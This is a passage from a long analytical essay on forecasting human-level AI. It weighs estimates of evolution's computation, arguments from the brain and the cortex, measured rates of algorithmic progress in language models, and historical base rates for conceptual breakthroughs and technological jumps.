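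Even if the program is short, it may be hard to find. A 100-bit key fits in 13 bytes, but there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible keys. Trying them all at 10^15 per second would take 40 million years. A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, which allows about 10^2,400,000 possibilities. So the size of the genome shows that a short solution exists, but not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time.

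The key is an extreme case because a lock doesn't indicate when a guess is nearly right. If it clicked whenever one more digit was right, 100 tries would be enough. The difficulty of finding a program depends mostly on whether half-right versions work well enough to guide the search. Cotra doubted that half-right versions of a design as compact as the genome would. A model with 750 million parameters that performed 10^16 FLOP/s would use each parameter in over ten million operations a second, whereas ordinary networks perform about 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run. She thought researchers would have to learn how genes encode a brain, or invent something equally good, to build such a model, and that there was little evidence that gradient descent could then find the right settings.

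### How much searching evolution did

Evolution did find such a program, without understanding anything. Genes varied at random, and variants that helped animals reproduce became more common. Since each step built on animals that already worked, the search was nothing like guessing a key. But it was enormous, and Cotra estimates how much computation the animals' nervous systems performed along the way:

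1. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.
2. Most animals in that time were tiny. There are between 10^20 and 10^22 nematode worms alive today, so she assumes an average population of 10^21 animals with nervous systems like theirs.
3. A well-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each animal performed about 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they performed 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s.
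4. Over the whole period this comes to 10^16 × 10^25 = 10^41 FLOP.

The estimate is rough. In a later passage, Cotra puts the rate at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which would lower the total to about 3 × 10^40 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of animals. They estimated that all living insects have about 10^24 neurons in total, raised this to 10^25 to allow for other animals, and asked how fast a computer would have to run to simulate a billion years of their activity in one year. Their answer was between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, although the neuron models they list imply a lower end of about 10^34. A year at 10^34 FLOP/s is about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's total. The most detailed models would require ten billion times as much.

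No available computer could come close to replaying all of evolution. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would take about 3 × 10^13 years to perform the required 10^41 FLOP, over 2,000 times the age of the universe. If AI depended on such a replay, it wouldn't arrive within any period that forecasters care about.

But engineers wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, as in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Bigger brains use more energy and slow growth, so selection often worked against them. A designer could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

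Cotra uses AlphaStar to show how much less computation training can need than evolution did. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP, as much as the animals in her estimate of evolution's computation together performed in a hundredth of a second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like creatures with neurons, but it beat nearly all human players at StarCraft II. This is strong evidence that engineers can improve greatly on natural selection, at least for a single game with a clear score. It is much less certain that they can do as well for general intelligence.

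The figure of 10^41 is also too low in one respect, because it covers only nervous systems. Animals evolved among weather, prey and rivals, and a simulated search would have to compute an environment too. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the particles, it would be infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom think that much accuracy is unlikely to be needed, and expect that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. That sounds right, but nobody knows how simple the environment could be, and designing one that leads to general intelligence might itself take a new idea.

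Time is a separate problem because a larger computer can test more creatures at once, but each generation can start only after the previous one finishes. If the search needs 100 million generations and each takes a day to simulate, it lasts about 270,000 years however many chips are available. At one second per generation, it takes about three years. Using real robots instead of a simulated world would avoid the computation needed to simulate that world, but the search could then run no faster than real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this could take millions of years.

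### Does the existence of humans show that intelligence is easy to evolve?

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued more generally that if a blind process like evolution could produce intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do it before long, just as birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might need so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may not show how likely it was.

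Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand. According to the self-indication assumption, a person who exists should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because God creates 100 times as many people if the coin lands tails. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all humans. On that view, a person's existence is not evidence about how the coin landed.

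Under the self-indication assumption, it is overwhelmingly more likely that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some people will object to settling a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the existence of humans doesn't show how easily intelligence evolves, so the evidence has to come from parts of the evolutionary record that observers would not be certain to see.

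Intelligence also evolved in animals that are not human ancestors. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, but the last ancestor they share with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also evolved complex behaviour separately. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, although nobody had trained her to. Humans would exist whether or not any of these animals were intelligent, so their intelligence is evidence that evolution can produce complex learning from a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck.

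This evidence covers only part of the path to human-level intelligence. The worm already had neurons, and it may have had some other lucky feature that all its descendants inherited. Octopus brains might work in a way that can't be extended to human level, just as chess programs can't be. And no other living species has human-level intelligence, though that may be because humans took over the niche first.

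For the rest of the path, Shulman and Bostrom look at timing, using an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson. People each have an hour to pick several locks by blind trial, and we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, every hard lock takes about the same time on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, and about that much time is left at the end. Humans appeared when Earth had roughly a billion habitable years left out of five and a half billion, so evolution probably passed through fewer than eight very unlikely steps, and at most one since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated 6 million years ago.

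The physicist Brandon Carter used the same timing to argue that intelligence is rare. If it usually evolved quickly, he reasoned, it would probably have appeared on Earth much earlier. Its late arrival fits better with a process that usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter's argument is compatible with the evidence from animals, because most of the improbable steps could have come before the first nervous systems, and AI developers can skip those steps.

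Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it. Even if evolution needed no luck after the first neurons, it had 600 million years and perhaps 10^41 FLOP, so its success doesn't show how quickly engineers could find the algorithm with less time and compute.

### Byrnes's case for a simpler algorithm

Byrnes thinks the brain shows that there is a much better learning algorithm left to discover. His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the cortex is the main source of human intelligence and runs more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts with random settings. The algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it can't be specialised for life on the savannah, since people with the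 same brains invented farming, computers and rockets.

Nobody knows how the cortex works, and Byrnes points out that dozens of theories contradict one another. He expects whoever figures out the cortex to have a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. One example of his demanding standard for AGI is a system that founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He believes language models will never do such things.

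Byrnes guesses that his kind of AI could train on about one gaming graphics chip and reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. Measured against GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Spread over a billion seconds, it is 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes's guess is therefore possible, but it needs an algorithm that uses about as little compute as a brain plausibly could.

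He thinks the new approach would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligence, by which he means figuring things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. He counts from when the approach first does something impressive that points towards AGI, and he expects most of the work to come before then.

He attributes such a short gap to learning without imitation. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. A system that doesn't imitate has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did. Reaching the level of a good human player is then harder than going beyond it, which takes little extra research. If he is right, trends in language models would give almost no warning of such a system.

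The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in the comments on Byrnes's essay. He doesn't think a simple core means a short development. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. He also expects the first versions of a new algorithm to be inefficient, so somebody with a huge cluster would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He added that developers could combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text, which would make it useful earlier and its progress more gradual. Byrnes replied that adding imitation would interfere with real understanding and produce something no better than a language model.

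Greenblatt's argument is stronger than Byrnes's. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill, and Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. Byrnes's short gap requires nearly all the parts to come together at once, and he offers his figure of 0 to 30 person-years as a guess.

Another commenter objected that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. There might be twenty, which would easily fit in the genome, and each could be hard for people to discover. That would agree with Benson-Tilsen's view that evolution found many ideas people still lack, and it would mean slow progress both before and after human level. Someone else answered that a person who copies a finished steam engine piece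 by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in. Researchers who copy the brain could likewise have nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though evolution built the brain gradually.

Some critics doubt that the cortex relies on an undiscovered algorithm. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The same critic noted that several quite different network designs perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that design may matter less than scale. A commenter who had modelled other parts of the brain thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models lack something like the structures beneath it. If so, current systems need an addition rather than a replacement. The existence of the cortex can't settle which side is right, because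 nobody can yet explain how it learns.

Byrnes's argument also doesn't establish when the algorithm will be discovered. One reader saw no reason to expect it soon, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its algorithm. Another replied that experiments on the right scale have only recently become affordable. A brain may perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. That much computation cost around $200,000 in 2025, and he expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Researchers could then test many more candidate algorithms at full scale, but he thought this alone justified at most about a 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years" and adds that nobody knows.

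## What measured algorithmic progress includes and leaves out

The brain shows that a better learning algorithm is possible, but we can't tell from it when researchers will find one. Past algorithmic progress is also an imperfect guide to the date. Researchers have measured it many times and nearly always found it fast, but much of what they measured did not come from new ideas, and an idea that made something possible for the first time might not appear in their figures at all.

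### Holding performance fixed

Researchers usually pick a level of performance and track how much compute people need to reach it. The factor by which that amount falls is the gain in A, the efficiency term in effective compute.

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, made an early attempt to measure algorithmic progress in 2013. She compared gains from software and hardware over several decades in six domains, including chess, Go and physics simulations. For chess and Go, she estimated the gain from faster computers and credited software with the rest. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports her conclusion that software had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. She warned that her figures were probably optimistic, since people notice the problems that are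 advancing quickly.

One of her domains was mixed-integer programming, finding the best plan when some quantities have to be whole numbers. Hernandez and Brown extended her analysis with a benchmark of 1,892 such problems. Commercial programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of about 680,000-fold, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. The benchmark's designer ran a company that sold one of the programs, so he had a reason to show large gains. Hernandez and Brown also knew of no related field where measured progress was greater.

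The baseline in Hernandez and Brown's own study was AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the test pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match that accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and did half as much arithmetic in each. Over the seven years, efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, while hardware improved 11-fold.

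Small choices affected the measured gain. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes through the training data as after its full 90, and if its developers had stopped at 62, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted how the later networks' learning rate fell during training, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a statistical model to more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. At the 8-month rate, the compute needed falls nearly threefold per year. Growth in compute still contributed more to performance than better methods did.

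### Why current estimates differ

Newer estimates are mostly higher, and they disagree a lot. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They needed k first. Meta had trained three families of Llama models, each with a single recipe at several sizes, so differences within a family came from compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

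The estimate depends heavily on which model family k comes from. It is 4-fold a year with Llama 2 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9-fold.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, got even higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, he took several capability levels and, for each, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gave a 16-fold gain per year, and an average using his own weights gave about 60-fold.

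The individual lines ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable. Scher replied that he wasn't confident in any particular number. Overall, he expected 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. The commenter agreed that threefold was too low for the kind of progress Scher was measuring.

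Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger model BERT for 3 percent of the training compute, but only after BERT had been trained. To forecast human-level AI, we need to know how quickly better methods improve the most capable systems, and catch-up may be much faster than that.

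Ho explains that the estimates are so uncertain because researchers often don't know how much compute a model used, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. With only a few models to compare, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, per year. Statistical models avoid this problem but need strong assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though he adds that his estimate could easily change.

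The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. Because yearly gains compound, five years of progress comes to 243-fold at 3-fold a year and 100,000-fold at 10-fold a year. That difference is enough to move the date in a model such as Bio Anchors by many years.

### Better data

Ho finds his own best guess of 10-fold a year hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At that rate, its methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are recognisably similar.

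Better training data could explain part of measured algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). According to Ho, Millidge's evidence included the shift from raw web pages to carefully processed and often artificial text, and the large sums AI companies pay for data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of newer data and newer training recipes on small models. They took a public recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

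The two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but Patel and Han report 1.57-fold a year when both change together, or only about 15-fold over six years. This yearly rate is much slower than the threefold rate in the 2024 paper. Patel and Han give several reasons, including that some improvements help only in larger models and that training on particular kinds of data raises scores on easy benchmarks. Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering, because they have less capacity to spare for useless text.

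If most of the progress came from data, a high rate of measured progress doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of discovery. Filtering web pages takes skill and experiments, but the supply of pages is limited. Patel and Han say that this source of progress could stall unless artificial text can replace web pages, but they did not test whether it can.

Some estimates may also count the same improvement twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that better methods gave about a 4-fold gain a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that this includes work that only keeps new hardware running well. Suppose a company buys more chips but can use only 40 percent of their capacity, instead of the usual 60 percent, until engineers fix the problem. If an estimate counts the fix as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain in A, and also counts the new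 chips in C at the usual 60 percent, it counts the fix twice.

Byrnes, who says he is no expert on training language models, checked his view against a case with known costs. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now reaches the same performance for $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and more efficient use of the chips for 2.5. Because he chose these factors to multiply to 600, they show only that his account is possible.

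### What the transformer contributed

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the trend in language models. They put the gain reported in the 2024 paper at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If many separate improvements produced that gain, removing them one by one should make a model far less efficient.

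Ablations are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time. In ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network, gave 1.17-fold. Different learning rate schedules made almost no difference.

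Even these figures overstate the total. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from adopting the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the previous type of network, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Adding published estimates for three kinds of improvement they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a 290-fold gap.

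They then tested whether some improvements matter more at larger scale. The transformer's predecessor was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same web text, with up to 29 million parameters, and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They judged that no model could get the loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss fell with compute C according to a power law:

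loss − 1.9 = B × C^(−α)

B is a constant for each type of network, and a larger α means that extra compute helps more. α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get the avoidable part of the loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. Replacing four newer components of the transformer with older ones hardly changed α (0.089), so the steeper improvement came from the transformer itself.

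They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. The "Chinchilla" correction multiplied this by 3.7, after researchers found in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. The other improvements multiplied it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains can be added, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up 88 percent of the total.

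The total depends heavily on extrapolation. Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if the gap between the exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. Few people have tried to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also left out the reasoning models that appeared after 2023.

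The experiments better support the weaker claim that public changes to the learning method since the transformer have saved only a modest amount of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced the four newer components, they needed 1.33 times as much compute. Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold saving from model recipes over six years, and Byrnes guesses that the saving since 2018 is less than 10-fold. All the experiments were small, though, and companies keep many of their methods secret.

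### A gain that grows with compute

The LSTM results mean that the transformer's advantage can't be a single number. Suppose a new method's exponent is 1.2 times the old one's, and both perform equally well at some amount of compute C0, the crossover. Leaving out any loss that neither can remove, they improve like this:

- old method: loss = L0 × (C/C0)^(−α)
- new method: loss = L0 × (C/C0)^(−1.2α)

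If someone trains the new method with compute C, the old method needs C0 × (C/C0)^1.2 to match it. Dividing that by C gives the efficiency multiplier:

(C/C0)^0.2

At 10^5 times the crossover compute, the new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one, and at 10^10 times it is 100 times as efficient. Below the crossover, it is less efficient. At a thousandth of the crossover compute, it needs about four times as much compute as the old method.

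After the discovery, measured efficiency keeps rising as long as developers buy more computers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the multiplier in this example would grow by about 33 percent a year. A researcher comparing each year's models with the old method would record steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had improved the algorithm.

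The measured rate also depends on which models are compared. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2-fold relative to ordinary transformers. A forecast that multiplies growth in compute by a measured rate of algorithmic progress may therefore assume inventions that no one has made. If growth in compute slows, part of the algorithmic progress will also slow.

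### When the old method levels off

A multiplier also assumes that the old method would eventually get there. Suppose the old method's error rate never falls below 20 percent, however much compute it gets:

- old method: error = 20% + 80% × (C/C0)^(−0.5)
- new method: error = 100% × (C/C0)^(−0.5)

| Target error | Old method needs | New method needs | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 16 C0 | 6.25 C0 | 2.6 |
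| 22% | 1,600 C0 | 20.7 C0 | 77 |
| 20.1% | 640,000 C0 | 24.8 C0 | about 26,000 |
| 10% | impossible | 100 C0 | undefined |

A researcher who measured progress at 40 percent error would report a 2.6-fold gain and would have no reason to expect the new method could reach 10 percent. Near the old method's error floor, the multiplier can take almost any value. Below that floor, the multiplier is undefined, as Gundlach and colleagues also note when they define their measure.

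An advance can both save compute and add a new capability. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models were equivalent to about a 10-fold gain in compute on difficult science and mathematics questions. This comparison was possible because ordinary language models could already answer some of the questions. On a task where ordinary models fail at any size, the gain from the same advance couldn't be expressed as a multiplier. Byrnes therefore lists reasoning separately from efficiency, along with training on human feedback and the ability to handle images. Patel and Han think even the changes to model recipes mattered less for saving compute than for making large training runs work at all, for example by preventing numerical breakdowns. Hernandez and Brown likewise thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

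Researchers can measure efficiency only on tasks that some system has already done. The 44-fold gain starts in 2012 because that is when AlexNet succeeded, so nobody could have plotted the curve in 2011 to help predict AlexNet. For the same reason, no curve exists yet for human-level AI. The measured tasks are a biased sample because somebody had already found a good enough method for each of them. A fast average rate of progress on these tasks therefore doesn't show that a method exists for the next one.

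### Whether the trend contains breakthroughs

Someone who expects current methods to be enough could reply that past progress also needed breakthroughs, and that the trend already includes them. This is partly right, because the average rate of progress for language models from 2012 to 2023 includes the arrival of the transformer. Extending that rate therefore doesn't assume that there will be no more breakthroughs.

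But if Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, the trend is smooth mainly because compute grew smoothly. The transformer was a single advance, made in 2017, and its benefits grew with each larger training run. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes either that those benefits will keep growing, which depends on compute budgets, or that someone will discover another big idea when they stop. A decade with one such idea provides very little evidence about how long the next will take.

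Reasoning models offer a more recent test. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues found that extending the capability trend in September 2024, just as those models appeared, would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. In hindsight, progress on the study's scale sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But the best fit put the change in April 2024, months before the first reasoning model came out, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time. So even a big change of method can be hard to identify in the trend after it has happened.

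Detecting a missing breakthrough is even harder. Present methods might reach human-level AI with enough compute, or they might level off a little short of it. As long as the best systems are far enough below that plateau, researchers would measure the same decline in the compute needed for tasks already solved in either case, so they can't use the efficiency trend to determine which case is true.

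Trends in capability are somewhat better evidence. If scores on many different tasks flattened while compute kept growing, that would suggest a floor. Ho and colleagues found no such flattening in late 2025, and the rise in their combined score is a reason to doubt that current methods had a floor just above the systems of that time. It is a weaker reason to doubt a higher floor, or one in kinds of work that lack good benchmarks. The 38 benchmarks probably give too much weight to mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and work that takes years or has no clear right answer is hard to test with benchmarks.

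### Compute as an input to finding algorithms

Growth in compute may also determine how fast researchers find better algorithms, since they need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this idea to forecast the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

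They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

X is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The parameter λ gives the effect of extra experiments, and β gives how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to X^λ / A^β. When X grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at the value that keeps this ratio constant:

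growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of X

For example, suppose λ/β is 1, and both training compute and experimental compute grow 4-fold a year. Algorithms then also improve 4-fold a year, and effective compute grows 16-fold. If growth in both kinds of compute slows to 2-fold a year (half as fast in logarithms), algorithmic progress also slows to 2-fold, and effective compute grows only 4-fold.

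Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. Extending the past trend gives 2029 as the year AI systems complete month-long software tasks with 50 percent reliability, but the model gives 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the model's date is seven years later than the trend's.

They checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. As expected, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, although it levelled off a little for the largest models. They don't regard this result as decisive. The check also covers only the effect of training compute on performance, and the long delays depend just as much on the untested assumption that experiments drive algorithmic progress.

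That assumption is hard to test with historical data, because spending on experiments, the number of researchers and the quality of algorithms all grew together. Whitfill and colleagues also describe a version in which researchers' labour matters. This version gives the same forecast if labour growth slows along with compute growth, and shorter delays if labour keeps growing, which could happen if AI systems do more of the research. Their premise of steady growth is also in doubt, since METR's data suggest that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024.

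Other evidence does suggest that large algorithmic advances require large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a study by University of Chicago researchers, who reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that developing and validating the largest advances had taken a lot of compute. The worked example of a scale-dependent gain shows one reason, since anyone who tried the new method below the crossover would have found it worse than the old one and might have dropped it. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

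A missing insight may already be in a published paper that tested it only at small scale for lack of compute. If that is usual, more compute will bring human-level AI sooner, even though nobody can say which idea will work. This doesn't apply to an idea nobody has thought of, because nobody can run the experiment that would reveal it. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, A rises whenever researchers spend anything on experiments, so enough spending always produces the next improvement. If human-level AI needs an idea that experiments on existing methods don't lead to, a forecast built on that equation will be too early, even if it predicts the growth of compute accurately.

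## How long breakthroughs have taken in the past

If experiments on existing methods don't produce the missing idea, a forecaster can still look at how long similar ideas have usually taken. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, conceptual breakthroughs are rare and hard to extrapolate. Earthquakes are also hard to predict, but seismologists can estimate how often they happen. To do the same for breakthroughs, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count as similar.

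### Mathematical conjectures

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. Conjectures are a convenient reference class because settling one often takes a new idea, and the dates when people posed and settled them are on record.

Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports what AI Impacts found when it collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Many were still open, so averaging only the solved ones would have left out some of the longest waits. The researchers therefore used a Kaplan-Meier estimator. For each age, it takes the conjectures that were still open at that age, finds the share that stayed open a little longer, and multiplies these shares together. The result closely fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years:

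share still open after t years = 2^(−t/117)

This gives each open conjecture about a 0.6 percent chance of being settled in any one year, and about 6 percent in ten years. On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be settled in the next decade as one posed last year. That is a little surprising, since the easy conjectures should be settled first, leaving the hard ones.

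Bergal warns that the sample may be distorted. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the waits look too short, or ones that were hard, which would make them look too long. The rate at which conjectures are solved may also be changing. Scientific American describes at least two cases in which a language model, with little human help, solved an open problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

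A conjecture is also a narrower target than human-level AI, because mathematicians have to settle one exact statement while AI researchers can use any method that works. But a proof only has to be correct, whereas an idea about intelligence also has to work on a real computer.

### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) measures a jump by how many years the same advance would have taken at the previous rate of progress. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, a jump that AI Impacts (2015, updated until 2021) puts at about 7,000 years of progress.

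The researchers examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. Twelve of the trends (32 percent) had at least one such jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of one in any given year, or 1 percent per decade. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps.

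Jumps and new ideas don't always occur together. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer thought a giant ship would be worth having. Penicillin was a major discovery but produced no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of more than ten years' progress. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier progress in image recognition (though the earlier data covered just two years), and chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. The low rate of jumps is therefore poor evidence that new ideas are rare, and better evidence that most of them don't abruptly change what people measure.

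Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Missiles got faster and flew further for years before one could cross an ocean, so anyone following rockets could have predicted that the record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would jump once they had the range. High-temperature superconductors were much harder to foresee. Physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted above 90. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

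Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect progress afterwards to be faster than the old trend.

### A pattern found in too few points

In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) tried to predict the timing of revolutions without predicting what they would be. He listed turning points in human history and found that the time left until about 2040 roughly halved from each one to the next, so the intervals between them shrink to nothing around that date. Taking a lifetime as 80 years, he placed the start of modern humans' spread from Africa 2^9 lifetimes before that date, agriculture 2^7, writing 2^6, and so on down to the personal computer and the World Wide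 Web at half a lifetime.

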